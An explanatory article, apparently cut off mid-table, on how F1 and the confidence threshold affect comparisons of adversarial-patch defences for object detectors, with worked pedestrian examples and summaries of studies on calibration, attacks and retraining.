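# F1 and confidence thresholds in comparing defences for object detectors

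## How a detector's output is scored

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds objects in an image and draws a rectangle, or box, around each one. Detectors pick out pedestrians for self-driving cars, count people in surveillance footage and look for faults on production lines. Attackers can make a detector miss a person in plain view with a carefully designed change to the image, sometimes just a printed sticker on the object. Researchers have proposed many defences, and to compare them they need a score for how well the detector performs with each.

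One such number is F1, which combines the share of the detector's boxes that are right with the share of the real objects that it finds. The detector gives every box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system discards boxes that score below a chosen confidence threshold. A detector has no single F1, because changing this threshold usually changes F1. Defence A may therefore beat defence B when both run at a threshold of 0.5, but lose to B when each runs at its own best threshold, even though the images, the attack and the boxes are the same in both comparisons.

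### What a detector returns

A detection consists of a box, a class label ("car", "person") and a score for the detector's confidence in that label (*What's in the Black Box?*, 2022). Some detectors also compute an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, 2024).

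Most detectors first produce a cluster of boxes around each object, although ideally there would be only one. Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) explain the clustering in *Learning non-maximum suppression*. The detector scores many candidate boxes independently. Two candidates that cover the same pedestrian contain almost the same pixels, so they get almost the same score. Training makes this worse because it usually treats a slightly displaced box as a correct example too.

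To thin out the cluster, software needs a measure of how much two boxes overlap. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two 10-by-10-pixel squares, one shifted sideways by 3 pixels, share 70 pixels and together cover 130, so their IoU is about 0.54. If the shift is 4 pixels, they share 60 and cover 140, and the IoU drops to about 0.43. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

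The usual way to thin out overlapping boxes is greedy non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats with the boxes that remain. In a face-detection example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 60 raw boxes score above the threshold. Suppression with an IoU limit of 0.3 leaves two, one centred exactly on a face and the other within a couple of pixels of a face's centre.

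Suppression is harder in crowds. If two pedestrians stand close together, a low IoU limit deletes the second pedestrian's box as a duplicate, while a high limit lets real duplicates through. Hosang and colleagues argue that in such scenes greedy suppression has to sacrifice either precision or recall, whatever the limit. Some newer detectors (the transformer-based DETR family) learn to output one box per object and skip suppression.

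The textbook applies the score threshold first and suppression second. With plain greedy suppression, the order does not affect the result, because only a higher-scoring box can remove a given box, and any threshold that keeps the lower-scoring box also keeps the higher-scoring one. An evaluator can therefore run suppression once, store the remaining boxes and apply any number of thresholds to them.

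### Matching boxes to objects

To score the list, evaluators compare it with boxes that human annotators have drawn around the real objects. Many of the conventions come from the Pascal Visual Object Classes challenge, an annual competition that ran until 2012, and Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, set them out. The comparison runs separately for each class, so a box with the label "car" can only match a car. Within a class it goes like this:

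1. Sort the predicted boxes by confidence score, highest first.
2. Take the first box and compute its IoU with each real object that no earlier box has matched.
3. If the largest of these values reaches a set minimum, usually 0.5, match the box to that object and count a true positive.
4. If it does not, count a false positive.
5. Go on to the next box. When the boxes run out, count every unmatched object as a false negative, that is, a miss.

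The survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) presents the same kind of greedy matching as a short algorithm. (Sources differ on whether an IoU of exactly 0.5 passes; it hardly ever matters.)

A box is a false positive if it lies on empty background, fits its object too loosely, or carries the wrong label. An otherwise correct box is also a false positive if a higher-scoring box has already matched the same object. Everingham and colleagues counted five boxes on one object as one correct detection and four false ones, and made competitors responsible for filtering out the duplicates.

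Sources differ on which box gets the object when several boxes match it. In *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, Padilla, Netto and da Silva give the object to the box with the highest IoU, whatever its score, and attribute that rule to the Pascal challenge. In their worked example, the object goes to a box with a score of 0.54 instead of one with a score of 0.71. The challenge organisers' own account assigns the object by score, which is more convenient for anyone who intends to vary the confidence threshold. If matching runs from the highest score downwards, only higher-scoring boxes can affect whether a box counts as true or false, so raising the threshold removes the lowest-scoring boxes without changing the result for the rest. Under the highest-IoU rule, raising the threshold can change the result for the remaining boxes. In the worked example, a threshold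 of 0.6 removes the box that was given the object, and the evaluator has to reassess the 0.71 box.

It is easy to confuse the IoU minimum with the confidence threshold, particularly as 0.5 is a popular value for both. The IoU minimum concerns geometry. It fixes how well a box must fit before an evaluator calls it correct, and it has no effect on which boxes the detector puts out. The confidence threshold concerns the score, and it settles which boxes the evaluator looks at in the first place. A box with a score of 0.99 can fail the IoU minimum because it sits half off its object. A perfectly placed box with a score of 0.10 never gets as far as the IoU test if the threshold is 0.5. (The limit inside non-maximum suppression is a further setting again, and it compares predicted boxes with each other.)

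Most classification problems have a fourth count, the true negatives, for cases where the model rightly reports nothing. Detection evaluators leave it out because a true negative would be a box that the detector rightly did not draw, and Padilla and colleagues observe that any image contains infinitely many of those. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the same reason. Even if box corners may only fall on whole pixels, an image of 640 by 480 pixels has room for more than 23 billion different rectangles. With so many true negatives, accuracy would be near 100 per cent for any detector, even a useless one. Measures such as the false positive rate have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues list a false positive rate among their robustness measures, with true negatives in the denominator, but computing it for a detector would require first deciding how many empty boxes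 an image contains.

### Precision, recall and F1

That leaves true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Write D for the number of boxes that survive the confidence threshold and G for the number of real objects. Every surviving box is either a true or a false positive, so D = TP + FP. Every real object is either found or missed, so G = TP + FN. Then

precision = TP / D

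recall = TP / G

Precision is the share of kept boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that a kept box matches. A detector can easily do well on only one of them. For example, if an image contains ten objects and the detector draws a single correct box, on the most obvious one, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.1.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

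The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. For the detector with one box, the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.55, while F1 is 0.18.

There is a simpler form, which makes it much easier to see what a change of threshold does. Substitute the two fractions. The numerator becomes 2TP² / (D × G). The denominator is TP/D + TP/G, which equals TP × (D + G) / (D × G). Divide the first by the second, and the products D × G cancel along with one factor of TP:

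F1 = 2TP / (D + G)

G depends only on the test images, so the threshold affects F1 only through TP and D. Since D + G equals 2TP + FP + FN, F1 penalises a false box and a missed object equally, which may not suit every purpose.

Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) object in *Localization Recall Precision* that F1 is undefined when a detector has no true positives, even if it has drawn boxes. This is true of the harmonic-mean form, because precision and recall are both 0 and the formula divides 0 by 0. The simpler form, which uses counts, gives 0, as it should. They also object that F1 ignores how tightly a box fits, which the simpler form does not fix. If the IoU minimum is 0.5, a box with an IoU of 0.51 counts as much as one with an IoU of 0.95. F1 also treats confidence scores of 0.51 and 0.95 the same if both are above the threshold.

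Here is a small example. An image contains five pedestrians, and after suppression the detector returns eight boxes.

| Confidence score | Matches a real object? | At a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | kept |
| 0.90 | yes | kept |
| 0.80 | no | kept |
| 0.70 | yes | kept |
| 0.55 | no | kept |
| 0.40 | yes | discarded |
| 0.30 | no | discarded |
| 0.20 | no | discarded |

At a threshold of 0.5 five boxes remain. Three of them match pedestrians and two do not, so there are 3 true positives and 2 false positives. Two of the five pedestrians have no box, which makes 2 false negatives. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/5. F1 is 2 × 3 / (5 + 5), again 0.6. (The three figures agree because D and G both happen to be 5.)

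The two missed pedestrians count equally in F1 at a threshold of 0.5, but they were missed for different reasons. One has a well-placed box with a score of 0.40, which the threshold removed and a lower threshold would recover. The other has no matching box anywhere in the list, so changing the threshold would not help.

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold varies, so it doesn't require choosing a single threshold. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes.

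### Attacks and defences

An adversarial patch is a region of the image, typically a rectangle, whose contents an attacker designs to cause detector errors. Attackers can print patches as stickers or posters, or put them on clothing. Other attacks change the whole image too slightly for a person to notice.

A hiding attack, which Nguyen and colleagues call "object vanishing", makes a detector miss objects that are present. In their description, the attacker searches for a change to the image that lowers the objectness or class scores of the candidate boxes. The threshold matters so much in this field because the attacker only has to push a box's score below it. If an attack on the image with five pedestrians took the 0.70 box down to 0.45, an evaluator working at 0.5 would record a third miss, though the box would still be in the detector's output. Attackers may also try to create boxes where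 there is nothing, which adds false positives, or to change an object's label, which adds a false positive under the wrong class and a miss under the right one.

An attack can greatly lower a detector's mAP. Nguyen and colleagues ran a hiding attack named TOG on two widely used detectors, letting it change each pixel value by at most 10 steps out of 255. The mAP of Faster R-CNN fell from 58.1 to 40.2 per cent, and that of YOLOv3 from 52.8 to 32.1 per cent.

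Defences fall into a few main kinds, though papers classify them differently. One kind cleans or masks the input. It tries to locate the patch, then covers it, removes it or paints over it before the image reaches the detector. *DisPatch* (2025), for example, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to regenerate the image, then replaces the suspicious regions of the original with their regenerated counterparts.

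A second approach is to retrain the detector, most often with attacked images among the training examples. *IPG* (2025) points out that the detector may then become robust only to the patches used in training. A patch can sit in so many positions relative to an object that making a new one for every training step is impractical.

Some defences of either sort come with a proof that the detector's output will withstand any attack within stated limits. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) treats these "certified" defences as a separate class and notes that they rest on strict assumptions, for instance about the size and number of the patches. The rest are empirical defences, and the only evidence that they work is how well they score in tests.

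The remaining approach is to raise an alert when an image looks tampered with. *DisPatch* criticises such defences because an alert doesn't help the detector find the objects. A defence that only raises alerts leaves the detector's boxes and scores unchanged, so its F1 under attack is the same as with no defence. Evaluators therefore have to judge the defence by counting its alerts on attacked and clean images.

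## How F1 changes with the confidence threshold

The eight boxes from the pedestrian example show how F1 changes as the threshold falls. The threshold starts high enough to keep only the highest-confidence box, then drops to add one box at a time. The image contains five pedestrians, so G stays at 5 and F1 is 2TP / (D + 5).

| Lowest score kept | Is the new box right? | TP | D | Precision | Recall | F1 |
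|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.4 | 0.571 |
| 0.80 | no | 2 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.6 | 0.667 |
| 0.55 | no | 3 | 5 | 0.600 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| 0.40 | yes | 4 | 6 | 0.667 | 0.8 | 0.727 |
| 0.30 | no | 4 | 7 | 0.571 | 0.8 | 0.667 |
| 0.20 | no | 4 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.8 | 0.615 |

F1 reaches its maximum, 0.727, at any threshold above 0.30 and up to 0.40, since all of these keep the same six boxes. The popular setting of 0.5 gives 0.600. F1 also has smaller peaks at 0.90 and 0.70, so someone who lowered the threshold only until F1 first dropped would stop at the 0.90 peak, where F1 is 0.571.

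Lowering the threshold never reduces recall. When boxes are matched in descending order of score, a lower threshold adds boxes without changing earlier matches, so TP rises or stays the same while G is fixed. In this list, recall never exceeds 0.8 because one pedestrian has no matching box.

Precision can rise or fall with each new box, because the box adds to D whether it is right or wrong. In the table, precision falls to 0.667, rises to 0.750 and falls again to 0.600. Over a long list it tends to fall, because low-scoring boxes are wrong more often.

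### When extra boxes raise F1

Suppose the current threshold keeps D boxes, of which TP are right, and F1 is F. A lower threshold admits m more boxes, of which t are right. The new F1 is

new F1 = 2(TP + t) / (D + G + m)

Since F = 2TP / (D + G), the term 2TP equals F × (D + G), and the new F1 becomes

new F1 = [F × (D + G) + (2t/m) × m] / [(D + G) + m]

This is a weighted average of F, with weight D + G, and 2t/m, with weight m. It is higher than F exactly when 2t/m is higher than F, or in other words when

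t/m > F/2

The left side is the precision of the new boxes alone, so adding them raises F1 exactly when that precision exceeds half the current F1.

Under this rule, adding a correct box, which has a precision of 1, always raises F1, and adding a wrong one, which has a precision of 0, always lowers it unless F1 is already 0. The rule is more useful for groups of boxes. For example, a detector that keeps 1,000 boxes on images with 1,000 objects and gets 600 right has an F1 of 0.6. If a lower threshold adds 100 boxes, F1 stays the same if 30 of them are right. It rises to 0.605 if 35 are right, even though most of the new boxes are wrong, and falls to 0.595 if only 25 are right.

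*CT Scans As Video* (2026) has a threshold table that illustrates the rule, for a detector of bleeding in brain scans run on its training images. F1 rises from 0.937 at a threshold of 0.50 to 0.946 at 0.20, then falls to 0.932 at 0.05. Precision and recall at two neighbouring thresholds determine the precision of the boxes scored between them. Boxes scored from 0.20 to 0.30 have a precision of about 60 per cent, which is above half the current F1 (half is 47 per cent), so including them raises F1. Precision is only about 25 per cent for boxes scored from 0.10 to 0.20, so including those lowers it.

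### Half of the best F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived a formula for the best threshold for classifiers that label each example positive or negative according to a score. In their proof, they compared F1 when the examples in a narrow band of scores count as positive with F1 when they count as negative. Counting them as positive is better if the ratio of true positives to false positives within the band is at least TP / (TP + FP + FN), where the three counts come from the classification with the highest F1.

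Now suppose that the scores are calibrated, which means that a score equals the probability of being right. At a score of s the ratio is then s / (1 − s), and the condition simplifies to

s ≥ TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = (best F1) / 2

For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. The best threshold is 0.45 for a classifier whose best F1 is 0.9, and 0.20 for one whose best F1 is 0.4. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold for calibrated scores is never above 0.5. When Lipton and colleagues assigned subject headings to biomedical articles, the heading "Humans" had a best F1 of 0.916 at a threshold of 0.458, and "Adult" had a best F1 of 0.700 at a threshold of 0.350.

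In the eight-box list, half of the best F1 is 0.364, which does fall between 0.30 and 0.40. That is luck, because eight boxes are too few to show whether scores are calibrated.

Whether an example should count as positive to maximise F1 therefore depends on the other examples in the test set. Lipton and colleagues describe an example with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the set, the example should count as positive. If there are many other examples, all with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and only examples with a probability above 1/3 should count as positive, which excludes this one.

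They also consider an uninformative classifier, which gives every example the same score. It maximises its expected F1 by calling everything positive, however rare the positives are. Every group of examples has the same precision, b, which is the share of positives in the data. Half the current F1 is always less than b, so by the marginal rule, calling more examples positive always raises F1. With everything called positive, F1 is 2b / (1 + b), or 0.67 if half the examples are positive and 0.18 if a tenth are.

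Detection differs from this setting in two ways. First, a classifier scores every example, including the positives it misses, while a detector may draw no box at all on a real object. The formulas still hold, because G includes such objects, but F1 and the best threshold are both lower. If the detector draws no box on one of five pedestrians, F1 cannot exceed 0.889 even with no false boxes, and the best threshold for calibrated scores cannot exceed 0.444. If the scores are uninformative, so that all N boxes have the same precision q, keeping every box is still best, but F1 is 2qN / (N + G). This equals the classifier's formula only if every object has a matching box.

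Second, each object can match only one box, so a duplicate counts as a false positive however well it fits. A detector that scores each box from its pixels alone therefore scores duplicates too high, and suppression doesn't remove all of them. The marginal rule still applies unchanged if boxes are matched in score order.

### Scores that mean different things

A detector is calibrated if, at every score, the fraction of boxes that match a real object equals the score. For example, 70 per cent of the boxes with a score of 0.7 should match one. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) defines calibration this way, using precision where the definition for classifiers uses accuracy. Missed objects have no score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, so they don't affect calibration, and a detector that finds only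 one pedestrian in ten can still be perfectly calibrated.

Most detectors fall short of this. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, found that trained detectors typically do not assess their own uncertainty reliably. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, sorted boxes into bins by score and compared the average score in each bin with the precision there. For Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, the average gap was 12.8 percentage points on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They then used separate images to fit a correction that mapped each score to a new one, which reduced the gap to 1.3 points. Average precision stayed at 44.1 per cent.

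Average precision stayed the same because it depends on the order of the boxes, which the correction barely changed. The same holds for the best attainable F1. A second detector might return the same eight boxes with confidence scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.87, 0.83 and 0.78. Its best F1 is again 0.727, now at a threshold of 0.87. A threshold of 0.9 keeps the five boxes that 0.5 kept in the first detector, while 0.5 keeps all eight and gives an F1 of 0.615. The two detectors are equally good at finding pedestrians, but their F1 differs at a threshold of 0.5.

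Ye, Chai and colleagues proved the general version for classifiers in *Optimizing F-Measures* (2012). No classifier has a higher F1 than one that applies the best threshold to the true probability, and any score that ranks examples in the same order as that probability can reach the same F1. Real scores don't rank examples perfectly, though. In *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (2015), Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet show that setting a threshold on an ordinary classifier's scores can fall short of the best possible F1, and they recommend training that weights false positives and misses differently. An evaluator who doesn't retrain the detectors can only adjust the threshold.

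The threshold that gives the highest F1 can differ widely between detectors. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that find objects described in a text prompt, in this case cowpea flowers and pods. F1 was highest at a threshold of 0.41 for SAM3, 0.30 for Grounding DINO, 0.24 for YOLO World and 0.10 for OWLv2. A threshold of 0.5 would keep most of SAM3's boxes but almost none of YOLO World's or OWLv2's. Scores are hard to compare even within one detector, since the same object might score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15 with another.

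Calibrated detectors of different quality should have different best thresholds, because the best threshold for a calibrated detector is half its best F1. If its best F1 is 0.20, for example, its best threshold is 0.10. Comparing a detector's best threshold with half its best F1 therefore helps distinguish poor calibration from a difference in quality. The brain-scan detector had its best F1, 0.946, at a threshold of 0.20 instead of 0.47. Boxes that scored between 0.20 and 0.30 were right about 60 per cent of the time, so the detector's scores were too low, at least on its training images.

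*TRUE-Colon* (Doerrich, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of an apparent difference between detectors can come from their confidence scores. Doerrich and colleagues ran polyp detectors on recordings of complete colonoscopies. At a common threshold of 0.2, RT-DETR raised an alert on 72.0 per cent of the frames with a polyp and YOLOv8 on 50.8 per cent. But RT-DETR also gave false alarms on 8.2 per cent of the frames without one, against 2.0 per cent for YOLOv8. Doerrich and colleagues then gave each detector its own threshold, so that both gave false alarms on 4 to 5 per cent of polyp-free frames. At these thresholds, RT-DETR raised an alert on 65.1 per cent of the frames with a polyp and YOLOv8 on 60.5 per cent, so the gap shrank from 21 percentage points to less than 5.

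The threshold a detector needs also depends on its training images. On these recordings, a Faster R-CNN trained on one polyp collection needed a threshold of 0.20 to bring false alarms near the target. The same design trained on another collection needed 0.99, and even then gave false alarms on 6 per cent of polyp-free frames. These thresholds equalise false alarms rather than maximise F1, but they show that a score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how the detector was trained.

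### Several classes

Most detectors look for many classes, and an evaluator can apply one threshold to all of them or choose one for each. Using a single threshold is common. For example, Oksuz and colleagues cite a video detector that keeps only boxes scoring above 0.8, whatever the class. On the 80 classes of COCO, they found that the best thresholds differ widely between classes and between detectors, and a simple video detector they built became more accurate with a threshold for each class. They chose thresholds by their own error measure, optimal LRP, which also counts how loosely the boxes fit. Kuzucu and colleagues also set a threshold for each class, using validation images.

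Whether calibrated scores need separate thresholds depends on how the evaluator combines the classes. The average F1, often called macro F1, is the mean of the F1 scores for each class. The pooled F1, or micro F1, is a single score computed from the total counts for all classes. The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a test set has 900 cars and 100 bicycles, and the detector draws 900 car boxes, 810 of them correct, and 100 bicycle boxes, 30 of them correct. F1 is 0.90 for cars and 0.30 for bicycles, so the average F1 is 0.60, while the pooled F1 is 2 × 840 / (1,000 + 1,000) = 0.84.

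Pooled F1 can improve even when a detector stops reporting a whole class. If the detector stops reporting bicycles, the average drops to 0.45, as it should, but the pooled F1 rises from 0.84 to 0.853. It rises because the bicycle boxes had a precision of 0.30, which is less than half of 0.84.

For average F1, each class has its own best threshold. If the best F1 scores the two classes can reach are 0.90 and 0.30 and the scores are calibrated, the thresholds should be 0.45 and 0.15. With calibrated scores, pooled F1 needs only one threshold for both classes, which here would be about 0.43 or slightly higher. A bicycle box with a score of 0.3 should therefore be kept for average F1 but discarded for pooled F1. If the scores are not calibrated, pooled F1 may also need a separate threshold for each class.

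A weakness of averaging F1 across labels is that it rewards improvement on rare labels more than on common ones. Lipton and colleagues consider two labels, one with half the examples positive and one with a tenth. An uninformative classifier scores 0.67 on the common label and 0.18 on the rare one, an average of 0.42. Perfect predictions on the rare label would raise the average to 0.84, but perfect predictions on the common label would raise it only to 0.59. In their biomedical experiment, which had 26,853 subject headings, maximising the average produced some absurd thresholds. The heading "Platypus" had a best F1 below 0.0005 and a threshold of 0.00023, and the system predicted it for more than a third of the test articles.

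Another option is to compute F1 for each image and average over images. This is awkward for images with no objects, where F1 is 0 if the detector draws any boxes and undefined (0 divided by 0) if it draws none.

### Why the best threshold is hard to pin down

Choosing a separate threshold for each class requires enough objects of each class. Oksuz and colleagues mention that COCO's 2017 validation set contains nine toasters. With so few objects, a single box can greatly change the threshold that gives the best F1. In the eight-box list, if the annotator had drawn one pedestrian slightly differently, so that the 0.40 box just failed the IoU minimum, the best F1 would fall from 0.727 to 0.667 and the best threshold would rise from 0.40 to 0.70.

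Ye and colleagues derive bounds suggesting that rare classes need more data before F1 on a sample comes close to its long-run value. Lipton and colleagues found that the wrong threshold can give the highest F1 even on a large sample. For the uninformative classifier, the correct threshold is one that calls everything positive. But if the highest-scoring example in a sample happens to be positive, a threshold that keeps only that example can give a higher F1 on that sample. This can happen in samples of up to about 9,900 examples for a class that makes up 1 per cent of the data, and up to nearly a million for one that makes up 0.1 per cent. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, and it also inflates an F1 maximised on the test data.

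When the F1 curve is flat, the exact position of its maximum hardly means anything, even with plenty of data. *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging* (2026) reports an F1 of 96.5 per cent at a threshold of 0.025 and 96.6 per cent at 0.05 for a detector of crystal defects. Doubling the threshold changes F1 by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the exact choice hardly matters for that detector on those images. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) similarly explains that a flat curve of LRP error means the threshold is not critical, while a bell-shaped one means that it is.

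In *CAppleNet* (2026), which describes a detector for the stem and calyx ends of apples, the threshold that maximises F1 is particularly unstable. On the test images, F1 was 0.9035, 0.9043 and 0.9041 at thresholds of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and the developers adopted 0.15. On the 301 validation images, F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.336. The reported recall rises from 0.9189 to 0.9205 as the threshold goes up from 0.10 to 0.15. Raising the threshold cannot increase recall for a fixed list of boxes, so something else must have affected the figures, and a lead of 0.0002 in F1 is no reason to prefer 0.15 to 0.20.

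The threshold that maximises F1 also depends on how often objects appear, even if the detector behaves exactly as before. If we add two images without pedestrians to the eight-box example, and the detector draws false boxes on each with the same scores as the original false boxes (0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.20), there are still five pedestrians but three times as many false boxes. F1 is now 0.533 at a threshold of 0.40, 0.545 at 0.70 and 0.571 at 0.90, so the best threshold has risen from 0.40 to 0.90.

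This is consistent with the half-of-best-F1 rule, under which a lower best F1 calls for a lower threshold. The rule's threshold applies to the probability that a box is correct. The extra false boxes reduce that probability at every score, so a score of 0.40 now corresponds to a lower probability than before.

Test sets differ widely in the share of images that show no polyp. In the recordings of complete colonoscopies that Doerrich and colleagues used for testing, 86 per cent of the frames show none. PICCOLO is a collection of selected still images, and only one of its 333 test images shows no polyp. An evaluator who chose a threshold on that test set would therefore have only one polyp-free image on which to check for false alarms.

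## How attacks and defences move the best threshold

An attack changes the boxes' scores, so the threshold that gives the best F1 on clean images may not do so on attacked ones. A defence changes the scores again, often on clean images too.

### Three changes to the scores

Correct boxes can lose confidence, false boxes can gain it, and correct and false boxes can change places in the ranking. The table shows the effect of each change separately on the eight-box pedestrian list, for a system running at a threshold of 0.35, the middle of the range that gives the best F1 on the original list.

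| Change to the list | Precision at 0.35 | Recall at 0.35 | F1 at 0.35 | Best F1 | Thresholds that give the best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.8 | 0.727 | 0.727 | above 0.30, up to 0.40 |
| Every correct box loses 0.09 | 0.600 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.727 | above 0.30, up to 0.31 |
| Every false box gains 0.09 | 0.571 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.727 | above 0.39, up to 0.40 |
| The correct box at 0.40 and the false box at 0.20 swap scores | 0.500 | 0.6 | 0.545 | 0.667 | above 0.55, up to 0.70 |

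When correct boxes lose confidence, some drop below the threshold and recall falls. Precision falls too, because the false boxes stay. Lowering the threshold brings the lost boxes back. When false boxes gain confidence, more of them pass the threshold, so precision falls while recall stays the same. Raising the threshold corrects this.

A shift of 0.09 is too small to change the order of the boxes, so the best F1 is still 0.727 in both cases. A shift of more than 0.10 would change the order, for example by moving the false box at 0.80 above the correct box at 0.90.

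Once the order changes, there may be no threshold that restores the original F1. After the swap in the last row, the best F1 is 0.667, at a threshold of 0.70. The best threshold can also move down. If the correct box at 0.90 instead swaps scores with the false box at 0.20, the best F1 is 0.615, which requires a threshold of 0.20 or lower.

These effects can also occur without an attack. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors run on unfamiliar kinds of images, describes wrong boxes with high scores and correct boxes with low ones, in proportions that can differ by class and object size.

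### Halving every score

Suppose an attack halves every score in the original list. The eight scores are now 0.475, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.275, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Their order is the same, so AP and the best F1 (0.727) don't change, but the threshold that gives the best F1 is now 0.20. At a threshold of 0.5, no boxes remain and the system misses all five pedestrians. At 0.40, which gave the best F1 on the clean image, three boxes remain, two of them correct, and F1 is 0.500.

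An evaluator who re-tunes the threshold for each test condition would report an F1 of 0.727 both with and without the attack. This hides the failure, but it requires the annotations on the attacked image to find the new threshold. The operator of a surveillance camera has no annotations and usually doesn't know that an attack is under way. The operator could always use a threshold of 0.20, but on the clean image that keeps all eight boxes and lowers F1 to 0.615.

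Hiding attacks target the boxes on real objects, so a more realistic version halves only the scores of the four correct boxes. Two false boxes, at 0.80 and 0.55, then score higher than every correct box. The best F1 falls to 0.615, at a threshold of 0.20. F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is still 0, so re-tuning hides most of the damage, though the lower best F1 now shows some of it.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested whether lowering the threshold could recover boxes lost to darkness instead of an attack. They set the threshold of a road-scene detector on clear daytime images so that it would miss at most 20 per cent of objects. At night it missed 28 to 36 per cent. Lower thresholds brought the misses back within 20 per cent, but the detector then drew between 43 and 117 false boxes per image. Lowering the threshold could not recover every object,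 since 11 to 18 per cent had no matching box even when the detector kept every box that scored at least 0.001.

Lower recall at a fixed threshold does not prove that the best threshold has moved. When Taylor and colleagues gave misses and false alarms fixed relative weights, separate thresholds for each kind of weather did no better than a single one.

### When the detector reports the patch as a face

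An early study of face detectors shows an attack that both lowers the scores of real objects and adds high-scoring false boxes. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, pasted one patch onto every face in a standard collection of photographs. They used a threshold of 0.99 to keep precision high. The table gives their percentage results on the Easy subset of the images, with F1 calculated from the reported precision and recall.

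| Patch on each face | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 73.4 | 84.3 |
| Random noise, not optimised | 99.1 | 54.9 | 70.7 |
| Noise optimised to hide faces | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Improved patch, optimised to hide faces and itself | 98.2 | 20.6 | 34.1 |

The random noise covered part of each face and pushed some scores below 0.99, but it created almost no false boxes. The optimised patch hid nearly all the faces from the detector, which reported the patch itself as a face. The patch was about half as wide as the face, so a tight box around it has an IoU of roughly 0.25 with the real face and counts as false. Precision and recall are equal, so the detector kept as many boxes as there were faces, which is consistent with one false box per face.

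A higher threshold would not have helped, because the patches scored even higher than the real faces. This was a side effect of how Yang and colleagues made the patches. They lowered the scores only of candidate boxes that closely overlapped a real face, which left out boxes around the patch. By the end of the optimisation, the patches looked like faces to people as well. For the improved version, they also lowered the scores of boxes on the patch, and precision returned to 98.2 per cent.

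The first optimised patch lowers F1 much more than the improved one does. But an attacker who wants the detector to report no faces would prefer the improved patch, because the detector still draws a box on nearly every face with the first one. F1 alone does not distinguish missed faces from false boxes.

Yang and colleagues also reject AP, for two reasons. First, a patch may push every real face below the threshold without changing how the faces rank against the background, so the attack succeeds but AP stays the same. Second, the detector may report the patch as a face while still scoring the real face above the threshold, so the false boxes lower AP even though the attack has hidden nobody. The first objection doesn't hold if the faces drop below background boxes in the ranking, as in the example where only correct boxes lose half their score, because AP then falls too.

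They preferred to report recall at a threshold with high precision, along with F-beta, a version of F1 that gives more weight to either precision or recall. Their formula is

F-beta = (1 + β²) / (β² / precision + 1 / recall)

This reverses the usual convention, which attaches β² to recall, so here a β below 1 favours recall. With β = 0.5, the F-beta under the improved patch is 0.24 by their formula and 0.56 by the usual one. They plotted F-beta against the threshold for four values of β, from 0.001 to 0.5, and reported the area under each curve. A smaller area means a stronger attack. Unlike AP, this area shrinks when all the scores drop together. But at β = 0.001, their F-beta is almost equal to recall, so false boxes hardly affect it.

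A threshold of 0.99 is also very strict. Even without a patch, the detector misses more than a quarter of the Easy faces at that threshold. A face whose score falls from 0.995 to 0.985 counts as hidden. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) warns that attack success at a high threshold can collapse when the threshold drops slightly.

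### Retraining

Retraining a detector can change its confidence on every image, attacked or not. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ARMOR* for a detector that finds cars in video from a fixed camera above a side street. The attacker puts a printed patch on a car's roof to hide the car from the detector. Wang and colleagues had 780 images for training and 63 for testing, and they reported AP and the mean confidence on real cars for each version of the detector.

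Their defence, ARMOR, has three training phases. The first is ordinary training on images from the site. The second blacks out everything outside the annotated car boxes, so that the detector has to rely on the cars. The third mixes those images with ordinary ones. In all three phases, patches of random pixels cover part of each car. The table shows the effect of each addition. The attack is a patch optimised separately against each finished version of the detector.

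| Training | Mean confidence, clean | Mean confidence, attacked | AP, clean | AP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
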